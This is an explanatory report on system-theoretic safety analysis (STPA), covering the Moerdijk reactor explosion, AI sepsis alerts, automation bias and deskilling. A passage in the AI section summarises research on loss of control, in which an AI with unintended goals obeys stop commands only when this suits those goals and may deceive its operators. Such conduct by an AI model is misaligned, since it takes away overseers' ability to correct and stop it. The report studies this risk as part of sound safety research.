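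Leveson bases her definition of risk as strength of control on this model. If analysts believe a reaction is impossible, they give it a probability of zero in a traditional calculation or leave it out. Under her definition, they would still ask what would keep the pressure down if the reaction did occur. But they could not use the answer to decide which of a thousand unlikely events to spend money guarding against.

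### The explosion at Moerdijk

The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant is one of Leveson's main examples. Shell had shut down one unit to replace the catalyst pellets in its two reactors. On the evening of 3 June, operators were restarting the unit by trickling warm ethylbenzene over the new pellets. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* is based on the Dutch Safety Board's report on the explosion. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is her method for investigating accidents with STAMP.

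The liquid had to wet all the pellets, because it carried heat away from them. The flows of nitrogen and ethylbenzene were too low at times, so parts of the second reactor stayed dry. In these dry zones, ethylbenzene reacted with barium chromate in the pellets and heated them. Once the pellets were hot enough, the ethylbenzene also reacted with copper oxide and released gas. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots.

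Gas normally left the unit through a separation vessel and a vent to the flare, which burned off excess gas. Liquid must not enter the flare, so a protection system closed the vent whenever the liquid in the vessel rose too high. It closed the vent at 22:16, as its designers intended, but this also trapped the gas. At about 22:47 the pressure began to climb from 7 bar, and within two minutes it had passed the reactor's collapse pressure of at least 93 bar. The relief valves could not keep the pressure down, because their designers had sized them for a problem with the hydrogen supply. The reactor exploded, and the separation vessel exploded 20 seconds later. The blast injured two people and threw debris up to 800 metres.

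The operators had made matters worse at 21:28 by turning up the heat, because they thought the reactors were warming too slowly. Their screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising. Shell's design data limited heating to 30 °C an hour, but the written instructions left out this limit, and the staff agreed on 50. The automatic controls were set up for normal production and were little help during a restart. Neither the panel operator nor the team leader had restarted this unit after a catalyst change, a job that came up only every three or four years.

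Alarms sounded throughout the shift while pressures and liquid levels fluctuated. The same had happened in earlier restarts, so the operators took it as normal. The alarm for high reactor temperature came 23 seconds before the explosion. (A later section discusses how people respond to frequent alarms.)

The belief that ethylbenzene was harmless came from a 1977 test at 130 °C, according to *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, an article from KIVI, the Dutch society of engineers. Leveson traces what happened afterwards. Shell tested a new catalyst in 1999 and 2000, but mainly for normal production and not under restart conditions. In 2011 the manufacturer changed its process, which left considerably more hexavalent chromium in the pellets. The manufacturer's safety sheet listed the new composition without pointing out the change. When Shell's staff assessed the catalyst in 2014, they assumed its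 properties had not changed and did no laboratory tests. A Shell safety engineer later explained, in KIVI's *Boom what happened*, that the company had left this reaction out of its tests for runaway reactions because it considered ethylbenzene inert, so it never ran the test that could have disproved that belief.

Shell had also received warnings. *Moerdijk Explosion*, the consultancy Aerossurance's summary of the official report, mentions a runaway reaction at Moerdijk in 1999 and an incident in 2010 at a Shell joint venture in Nanhai, China. The temperature at Nanhai rose hundreds of degrees above the earlier estimate, but Shell did not reconsider its assumptions.

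Government inspectors mostly checked once a year that Shell had the right procedures on paper, with a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. A Dutch court later found that Shell had not done enough to prevent the explosion. NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019) reports that the case also covered a separate leak of toxic gas.

### What a search for failed parts would miss

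Leveson concludes that none of the physical safety controls failed before the reactor and the separation vessel burst. This is probably right, but there is some doubt about the vent. It had closed and reopened earlier in the restart, but the second time it stayed closed, and the Safety Board could not explain why. Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, writes that the operator did not reset the vent after the liquid level returned to normal. Leveson thinks the software needs a closer look. If the software should have reopened the vent, then a component did fail.

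Her conclusion also applies only to equipment. Shell had a procedure for assessing the risks of changes, but its staff did not follow it when they changed the heating rate and the nitrogen flow. If the company counts as part of the system, it failed to meet its own specification.

Even so, engineers looking for broken equipment could easily have missed the danger. In a failure modes and effects analysis of the vent, they would have asked what happens if it stays open when the liquid is too high, or closes for no reason. They would not have listed closing at a high liquid level as a failure, because the vent was designed to do that. Suppose the protection system failed to close the vent once in 1,000 demands, and engineers improved this to once in 10,000. The flare would have been safer, but the gas would have been slightly more likely to stay trapped.

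A fault tree for "reactor bursts" could have included the closed vent, but only if an analyst had thought of a source for that much gas. A HAZOP team might have asked about "more pressure" and received the same assurance that the liquid was inert.

Analysts using STAMP might have believed this too, and would then have missed the chemical reaction. But they could still have found the problem with the vent by asking when it would be dangerous to close it. Closing it is dangerous when gas is building up, whatever the gas comes from.

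### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, prompts analysts to ask this question about every control action. It has four steps:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The people concerned decide which losses they want to prevent. Analysts list the hazards that could lead to them and turn each into a safety constraint. For example, "aircraft come too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart". Hazards describe the state of the whole system, so "brake failure" does not qualify.
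2. **Model the control structure.** Analysts draw the controllers, their control actions and the feedback they receive.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** Analysts go through each control action and ask when it could create a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** Analysts work out why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe action might not have its intended effect. Broken parts come in here, together with false feedback, missing requirements and misunderstandings.

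For the third step, Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, uses a table with a column for each of four kinds of unsafe control action. All four occurred at Moerdijk:

- **Not given when needed:** nobody stopped the restart when the temperature and pressure rose sharply.
- **Given when it creates a hazard:** the operator added heat while the flow to the second reactor was unstable.
- **Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order:** heating began after about 45 minutes of circulation, probably before the liquid had wetted all the pellets.
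- **Stopped too soon or applied too long:** the vent stayed closed after the liquid level had returned to normal.

### Applying STPA to a sepsis alert

Such a table is easy to fill in after an explosion, but STPA is more useful before a system goes into service, as in this hypothetical hospital case.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI tool that reads temperatures, blood pressures and laboratory results from patients' electronic records. The tool calculates a risk score for each patient and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold. The nurse examines the patient and, if necessary, calls a doctor, who can order antibiotics.

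The loss to prevent is the death or injury of a patient. One hazard is that nobody examines a patient who is developing sepsis, and another is that an alert draws a nurse away from someone in greater danger. The analysts therefore require a nurse to examine any patient with signs of sepsis within 15 minutes, and they require that alerts not interrupt more urgent care.

In the control structure, the tool directs the nurse's attention, the nurse examines the patient and informs the doctor, and the doctor controls the treatment. The tool receives feedback only through the electronic record, so its process model is only as current as the last entry. The table shows one unsafe control action of each kind, a scenario that could cause it, and the requirement that follows.

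| Unsafe alert | How it could happen | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given: a patient develops sepsis without an alert | Nobody has entered new readings for six hours, and the tool calculates a low score from the old ones | Treat readings more than four hours old as missing, and tell the nurse that there is no current score |
| Given when it creates a hazard: a nurse leaves an emergency to see a patient already on treatment for sepsis | The tool receives no information about treatment | Connect the tool to treatment orders, and repeat an alert for a treated patient only if the patient gets worse |
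| Wrong time: the alert comes after a doctor already suspects sepsis | The score depends on a blood test that doctors order only when they suspect sepsis | Exclude data that depend on this suspicion, and measure how long before it the alerts arrive |
| Stopped too soon: the alert disappears before anyone examines the patient | The nurse clears the alert by opening it | Keep the alert active until someone records an examination, and notify a second nurse after 15 minutes |

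The tool could meet its original specification in all four cases. Suppose it detects 90 out of 100 sepsis cases when developers test it on complete records. If 20 out of 100 sepsis patients on the wards have out-of-date readings and the tool misses them all, it will detect 90 per cent of the other 80, or 72 cases. The test result would still be correct for complete records, but the tool would be much less useful to nurses.

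The analysts should also check the new requirements. If programmers implement the second one by treating any order for antibiotics as treatment for sepsis, the tool might give no alert for a patient who receives antibiotics before surgery and then develops sepsis. As with the vent at Moerdijk, a safeguard against one hazard would have removed the protection against another. The analysts should therefore treat withholding an alert as a control action and ask when it would be unsafe. They might require a recorded diagnosis of sepsis before the tool withholds an alert.

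### What applications to AI have found

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a sepsis warning system that researchers in the Netherlands were developing for premature babies. They also studied the image generators that artists use to plan videos and a Canadian project to automate insulin doses. For each case they drew three control diagrams, covering different stages of development and use.

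One risk identified in the sepsis project, similar to the one in the table's third row, was that developers might train the model on data that already reflected a clinician's suspicion of sepsis. Missing feedback between teams was a common problem across the three cases. Developers often build a model with data that another group collected and processed, and the two groups have no regular way to tell each other about problems.

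They also found that a hospital's rules can change who controls whom. If doctors can decide whether to use a warning, it serves as feedback for controlling the patient's care. If the hospital requires them to use it, the warning becomes a control action that limits the doctors' decisions. The hazards can therefore change even when the software and its measured accuracy stay the same.

AI also makes part of the analysis harder because developers don't control exactly what a model learns, and may not understand it, even though they choose the model's training data and structure. An analyst could read the stored value that recorded the Mars lander's touchdown, but may find nothing as clear inside a large AI model.

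Rismani and colleagues conclude that STPA needs only a few adaptations for AI, and they wrote a guide for people without training in the method. The lead author did the analyses and, for the sepsis system, relied mainly on a preliminary meeting with its developers and a published paper. The study is good evidence that analysts can use STPA on AI projects and find plausible hazards, but much weaker evidence that the developers would otherwise have missed them.

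Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used the method in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* to study how people could lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system. They examined how an AI could undermine each part of a simple loop in which people control a process that contains the AI. The people might have no adequate constraints to enforce, because AI is developing faster than regulation. The AI might act so quickly that a command to stop it comes too late. It might also have goals that its designers did not intend, and obey the command only when doing so does not interfere with those goals.

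An AI with unintended goals might try to mislead its operators. This problem did not exist at Moerdijk, where more temperature sensors would have given the operators a better picture of the reactor. Barrett and colleagues reply that STPA already deals with organisations, whose members can also deceive their managers. But they accept that AI may differ in its speed and the scale of its deception.

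They did not consider systems with several AI agents or AI that modifies itself, and they leave open whether the framework would work for AI more capable than people. They also did not compare their framework with any based on another method, and do not claim that it is the best. As far as they know, no hazard analysis technique is guaranteed to find every hazard. Their table of causes may be a useful set of prompts, but the paper gives no way to tell whether another method would have produced a better one.

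### Can inadequate control explain any accident?

A sceptic could object that investigators can find "inadequate control" after any accident. Leveson writes in her Moerdijk analysis that under STAMP "the root cause of all accidents is the same", namely that the controls were inadequate to prevent the loss. This is true by definition, so no accident could prove it wrong. If a bolt snaps, an investigator can say that the company had inadequate control over its bolts. Leveson (2004) warned that accident models influence both the data investigators collect and the factors they identify as causes, and this must also apply to her own model.

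When she analysed the Moerdijk accident, she did not know exactly how Shell divided its responsibilities, so she inferred them. She accepts that her diagram almost certainly does not match the real organisation, but she thinks this makes little difference because somebody should have had each responsibility. However, an analyst who can decide after an accident which responsibilities should have existed will always find one that nobody fulfilled.

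Leveson tries to reduce hindsight bias by asking why each decision made sense at the time. This explains the operators' behaviour far better than calling it human error. However, a large plant relies on many assumptions that nobody has tested recently, and her analysis does not show that anyone would have singled out the catalyst before the explosion. The same problem affects *Analysis of Shell Moerdijk Accident by Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes*, a later study that applied STPA to the explosion and found many possible hazards.

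Traditional investigators can be just as vague, for example when they blame a "failure of management". A definition can also be useful without being testable. But the predictions analysts make with STPA do need testing, and analysts have to make them before they know what went wrong.

Those predictions have to be specific. For example, "If the vent closes while gas is forming, the pressure will rise beyond what the relief valves can handle" includes an action, a condition and a result, so engineers could check it with a calculation or a simulation and might find that it is false. "Management may not supervise the restart properly" is too vague because it would fit almost any accident.

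Analysts should also identify what would show that an assumption no longer holds. Leveson suggests that Shell could have monitored changes in the catalyst as a *leading indicator*, a measurement that warns of increasing risk before an accident. If Shell had done this before 2011, the manufacturer's change would have given it a reason to test the new pellets with ethylbenzene under restart conditions.

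Finally, a fair test has to count mistakes. If analysts list thousands of scenarios, one will probably resemble the next accident, so a single match proves little. Researchers also need to record the accidents that no scenario covered and the time analysts spent on scenarios that turned out not to matter. They need to compare the list with one from a HAZOP team that had the same documents and time and also did not know what had gone wrong. A later section looks at how far published trials have met these conditions.

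## How do people adapt to rules, automation and alarms?

The operators at Moerdijk had heard so many alarms during earlier restarts that they considered them normal. If an analyst had measured how operators respond to a rare alarm and used that figure in a fault tree, the figure would have been wrong on the night of the accident, even though the alarms worked. Analysts who calculate a failure probability assume that adding a safeguard will not change how people act. Much of the evidence on whether it does comes from ergonomics.

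### Why an error rate is not a property of a person

Ergonomists look for the causes of an error in the task's demands, the information displayed and the time available, and then redesign the work. When wartime pilots confused the landing gear and flap controls, psychologists gave the two controls different shapes instead of telling the pilots to be careful.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment that shows how much an error rate can depend on the display. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

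The error probability of a very experienced radiologist is 18 per cent when the software's suggestion is right and 55 per cent when it is wrong. The average therefore depends on how often the software is wrong. It is about 18 per cent if one suggestion in 100 is wrong, and 29 per cent if 12 in 40 are wrong, as in the main part of the experiment. Real systems err much less often than that, and no patient's health depended on the ratings in the experiment, so the size of the effect in a clinic is unknown.

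An analyst using THERP could allow for this by adjusting the error probability. The main difference is that the analyst then puts the adjusted figure into a fault tree, while an ergonomist might redesign the screen so that radiologists record their own rating before they see the suggestion. A hospital choosing between two designs would like the number as well, but if nobody has watched people use the new design, the analyst has to use a number from a different task.

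### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, the job as managers, designers and procedure writers picture it, from *work as done*, the job as people actually do it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on automated process plants, gives two examples of the difference. Some managers make operators keep a log so that they will pay attention to the instruments, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. An error probability for "operator monitors the automatic controls" would not have applied while the operators were running the process manually.

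Employers also depend on some of these departures. Written procedures cannot cover every situation, so managers expect operators to notice and fill the gaps. Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

Erik Hollnagel built a theory on this distinction. He uses *Safety-I* to mean aiming for as few things as possible to go wrong, and *Safety-II* to mean aiming for as many as possible to go right. Suppose a hospital's nurses give 10,000 doses of a drug and one dose is wrong. Under Safety-I, investigators study that dose. Under Safety-II, they also ask how the nurses got the other 9,999 right. They may find that nurses phone the pharmacy whenever a label looks odd, though no procedure requires it. A manager who knew only about the error might stop the phone calls to save time.

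Leveson objects to almost all of this in *Safety III*, not only to how Hollnagel portrays engineers' view of people. He writes that ordinary risk assessment assumes designers have foreseen everything that can go wrong. She replies that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed this, and that anyone who did would put the risk at zero and have no need for an assessment. She also accuses him of confusing workplace safety with the safety of engineered products, which she regards as almost entirely different fields. She is puzzled that he spends 200 pages attacking current practice and then recommends continuing it alongside Safety-II. If she has read him correctly, he is making the fairly modest proposal that people study normal work as well as continuing to investigate accidents.

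Her more important objection is that Safety-II puts nearly all its emphasis on operators. She thinks this resembles the approach of industries that have many accidents and blame them on the workforce.

Leveson is probably right that few engineers think they can foresee everything, although her evidence is mostly her own long experience, and neither she nor Hollnagel offers a survey. Part of her defence is that designers rely on operators to correct the machine's faults. Those designers may not think of people as components, but they are still predicting what people will do, and Bainbridge had given reasons to doubt that prediction almost 40 years earlier.

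### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators still do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. They must also watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes them worse at both.

Taking over from automation requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new temperature with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills decline without use, so an expert who has only watched for some years may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades. Operators also need to know what the process is doing now, which takes time. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for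 the process. An operator called by an alarm doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than usual because something is already wrong. Calling the supervisor may not help, since the supervisor is out of practice too.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. If the owner installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

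A made-up example shows how this affects a risk calculation. Suppose operators face 100 disturbances a year, 90 easy and 10 hard. They mishandle 1 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones, which makes 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 mishandled disturbances a year. The owner then automates the easy ones, and the computer handles them perfectly.

- If the operators stay as good as they were, they mishandle 1.0 a year, so automation has nearly halved the total.
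- If they get out of practice and mishandle 20 per cent of the hard ones, the total is 2.0, slightly worse than before.
- An analyst who applied the old average error rate of 1.9 per cent to the ten remaining disturbances would predict 0.19, which is too low by a factor of five to ten.

Bainbridge's argument therefore doesn't prove that automation makes a plant more dangerous. In this example, automation makes the plant safer as long as the error rate on hard disturbances stays below 19 per cent, and that rate has to be measured after the easy work has been automated.

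Her remedies depend on the plant. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If a process can fail within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. She says engineers should not build the plant if they can't provide that response and failure would be unacceptable. In other cases, operators could control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Practice should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

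### Unaided skill after using AI

Colonoscopy provides one of the few direct tests of this argument. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations without AI from the three months before the introduction and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre while the doctors got used to the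 tool. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3 per cent. This was no higher than before the doctors had the tool, and possibly lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. A hospital that compared only its AI days with its other days would conclude that the tool had added almost three points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had used AI before.

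The fall may also have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and the waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remained. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second, so any extra growths they missed were probably the less dangerous ones.

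In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
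|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Of the changes from the first phase, only the gain for inexperienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports a similar result from a single centre with AI in half its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years and 4,712 patients.

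Doctors, especially inexperienced ones, improve with time, which could hide a loss of skill in both studies. The Polish study largely avoids this problem because it covered only six months. In the Norwegian study, an average of 17 months separated the inexperienced doctors' first and last phases, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so dependence on the tool may be real but temporary. If so, the Polish result is more relevant than the Norwegian one to a hospital whose AI suddenly fails, because its doctors would have been using the tool the day before. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order.

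Losing some unaided skill may be acceptable if the software is nearly always available and usually right. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women described by Sánchez, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The radiologists' own skill still matters when the software is wrong.

### Checking the work of an AI

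A computer can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British mammogram readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

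Telling people about the problem may not be enough. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training received suggestions from a language model. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm. In another experiment, the same wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert, so part of the problem is how people respond to advice from any source.

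Programmers face a similar task when they use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software from a short request. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, usually because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault. This supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

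In interviews before the experiment, one user described checking an AI's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This is reasonable if errors are rare and do little harm. It also means the reviewer becomes less likely to catch an error as the system improves, so an analyst can't estimate undetected errors by multiplying the new system's error rate by the reviewer's old miss rate. If the AI makes an error in 10 per cent of tasks and the reviewer misses 20 per cent of those errors, 2 per cent of tasks contain an undetected error. If a better AI makes an error in 4 per cent of tasks and the reviewer now misses half of them, the figure is still 2 per cent.

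Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Many organisations nevertheless rely on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74 per cent of which depended mainly on people to evaluate the results. It also cites a comparison of two systems in which accuracy alone did not predict how much human review each needed. Their accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone, but people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's to reach the same reliability.

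There is also a gap between work as imagined and work as done in these experiments. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to observe how people supervise AI in their jobs. Employees who know their own code and will have to repair it may check more carefully than volunteers, or less carefully if they have a deadline.

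### When most alarms are false

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

Those results imply about 66 sepsis cases per 1,000 stays, with 22 correct alerts and 159 false ones. A hospital might lower the alert threshold to catch more cases. This could, for example, double the correct alerts to 44 but raise the share of patients without sepsis who trigger a false alarm from 17 to 40 per cent.

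| Per 1,000 stays | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 22 | 44 |
| False alerts | 159 | 374 |
| Cases found if nurses answer every alert | 22 | 44 |
| Cases found if nurses have time for 181 alerts | 22 | 19 |

The more sensitive alarm detects twice as many cases on a test bench, but nurses on a ward find fewer cases than before if they have time for only 181 alerts and can't tell in advance which are correct. Verifying the alarm alone would not reveal this, because the nurses' time limits how many cases they find.

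The evaluation measured the alerts but not how staff responded to them, so the number of patients harmed by ignored alerts is unknown. Sánchez explains that the hospitals had not noticed how poorly the model performed because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge the model's accuracy across thousands of patients. In control theory terms, the clinicians had no feedback about how accurate the alarm was.

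Fewer alarms are not always better, however. Bainbridge notes that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at controlling the process. This can only apply to alarms that require action. A nurse who dismisses 159 false alerts learns little about sepsis and may become more likely to dismiss the next alert.

### Methods for studying whole organisations

An experiment with one person and one screen leaves out the colleagues, managers and rules that also affect the work. Ergonomists have several methods for including them.

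In an *AcciMap*, a format that Jens Rasmussen devised, investigators divide a page into levels, with government at the top and equipment at the bottom. They place each decision or event at its level and draw arrows from causes to effects. An AcciMap of Moerdijk would have the dry pellets near the bottom, the decision not to test the new catalyst higher up, and the inspectors' yearly check of the paperwork above that. The diagram helps investigators look beyond the control room, but its arrows are only as good as their evidence. (Rasmussen's model of how organisations drift towards accidents belongs to the next section.)

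*Cognitive work analysis*, which also grew out of Rasmussen's research, describes the constraints on how a job can be done. Analysts begin by linking the system's purposes to the functions that serve them and the equipment those functions need. They then study the decisions people must make, the strategies available, how people and machines could share the work, and the skills required. For a sepsis alert, the purpose might be the patient's survival, one function would be noticing deterioration, and the equipment would include the electronic record. Nurses may change their routine in response to the alert, but these links still hold, so the analysis is less likely to go out of date than a list of steps.

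Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) is better suited to teams. Analysts draw separate networks for the tasks, the people and machines that communicate, and the information they use. They can then see when a decision depends on information held by somebody who has no reason to pass it on.

*NET-HARMS*, the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System, is a method for predicting risks. Analysts ask how each task could go wrong, and then how that would affect the tasks connected to it. In the sepsis example, if a nurse enters new readings late, a doctor who sees a low score based on the old ones may postpone an examination. Analysts who looked only at the nurse's task would record the late entry but not its effect on the doctor's decision.

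Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, used two related methods on an imaginary uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They first described the aircraft's work as networks. Then they "broke" individual functions in the first stage of a cognitive work analysis, and individual links in an EAST analysis, and asked what could follow. They sorted the resulting risks into five categories:

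- sub-optimal performance
- goal alignment, where the aircraft's goals may differ from those of the people it serves
- super-intelligence
- over-control
- enfeeblement, where people lose abilities that they have handed over to the machine.

Salmon and colleagues think existing defence design processes can deal with most of the performance risks. They consider goal alignment and super-intelligence new to conventional safety management, and recommend controls on the developers, within the AI and in the wider organisation.

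This is purely work as imagined, because nobody has ever done it. The researchers had no crew to watch or accident reports to read, and they could break only the links they had thought to draw. Analysts who have read about superintelligent AI may be more likely to find it among the risks. The five categories are therefore a list of questions for designers, and there is no evidence yet about how often each problem would occur. Enfeeblement is the easiest to investigate before anyone builds the aircraft, since pilots, doctors and programmers already hand part of their work to machines.

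## How does safety decline when nobody decides to reduce it?

Over months, doctors can come to rely on an AI tool and nurses can learn to dismiss its alerts, without any manager deciding that they should. Whole organisations can change in the same way. Experienced staff leave, maintenance slips by a few weeks, and inspectors come less often because nothing has gone wrong. Eventually a plant may be quite different from the one the engineers analysed.

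This undermines the fourth assumption behind a calculated failure probability, that the conditions of use remain the ones the engineers analysed and tested. At Moerdijk, the change came from outside, when the manufacturer altered the catalyst. Researchers who run system dynamics simulations mostly study changes that an organisation causes itself, often by succeeding in preventing accidents.

### A small model of precaution

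System dynamicists describe an organisation in terms of stocks and flows. A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bath or the experience of a workforce. *Flows* are the rates at which it fills and drains. A stock takes time to change, so people often see the effects of their actions late. Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* gives the example of a helmsman in a narrow channel. The ship responds slowly to the rudder, so the helmsman thinks nothing has happened, turns the rudder further, and ends up heading for the opposite bank.

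A model with one stock is enough to show how a safeguard can wear away the caution around it. The model is only an illustration. Its numbers are made up, and nobody has calibrated it against a real workplace. The stock is precaution, *P*, which runs from 0 (nobody takes any) to 1 (everybody makes every check). It follows three rules:

- Precaution fades by 20 per cent of its current value each year, as people forget, leave or get busy.
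- Minor incidents happen 10(1 − *P*) times a year, so less precaution means more incidents.
- Each incident reminds people to be careful and restores 0.05(1 − *P*) of precaution.

Multiplying the number of incidents by the effect of each one gives the inflow, and the fading is the outflow:

change in *P* per year = 10(1 − *P*) × 0.05(1 − *P*) − 0.2*P* = 0.5(1 − *P*)² − 0.2*P*

This is a balancing loop. When people become careless, they have more incidents, which make them careful again. Precaution stops changing when the inflow equals the outflow, or 0.5(1 − *P*)² = 0.2*P*. This gives *P* = 0.54 and 10 × (1 − 0.54) = 4.6 minor incidents a year.

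The owner now installs a device that prevents half the minor incidents at any given level of precaution. An analyst who assumes that people will act as before expects 2.3 incidents a year. But the device also halves the reminders staff get at any given level of precaution, which halves the inflow, so precaution settles where 0.25(1 − *P*)² = 0.2*P*. This gives *P* = 0.42 and 5 × 0.58 = 2.9 incidents a year, which is fewer than before the device was installed but more than the analyst expected.

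Severe accidents are a bigger problem. If they are proportional to 1 − *P* and the device does nothing to prevent them, they increase by 25 per cent as 1 − *P* rises from 0.46 to 0.58.

| | Precaution | Minor incidents a year | Severe accidents (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the device | 0.54 | 4.6 | 100 |
| Day of installation | 0.54 | 2.3 | 100 |
| One year later | 0.49 | 2.5 | 109 |
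| Two years later | 0.47 | 2.7 | 115 |
| Five years later | 0.43 | 2.8 | 123 |
| In the long run | 0.42 | 2.9 | 125 |

After a year, the owner would see that minor incidents had fallen by almost half and would probably call the device a success. If the plant used to have a severe accident on average every 20 years, it would now have one every 16, and nobody working there could tell the difference from experience.

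The result depends mainly on the assumption that only minor incidents restore precaution. If scheduled training restored it instead, the device would leave precaution at 0.54, minor incidents would fall to 2.3, and severe accidents would not rise. If training and incidents had each supplied half of the inflow of precaution before the device was introduced, severe accidents would rise by 13 per cent. The owner could cancel the effect by getting staff to learn twice as much from each remaining incident. If the device prevented at least one in five severe accidents, it would not increase severe accidents even in the original model.

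Marais and Leveson describe a similar pattern they call decreasing safety consciousness. They draw on René Amalberti, a French safety researcher who studied systems with less than one disaster per ten million events. Amalberti argued that eliminating more errors and breakdowns from such systems can make them less safe, because people need to notice some errors to stay aware of what is going on. Marais and Leveson conclude that preventing a disaster may require tolerating some incidents, and even some accidents. In the precaution model, at least, training is a better answer, since it restores precaution without anyone getting hurt. Researchers would have to measure how much precaution a real workforce gains from an incident, and the amount probably varies a good deal between workplaces.

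### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

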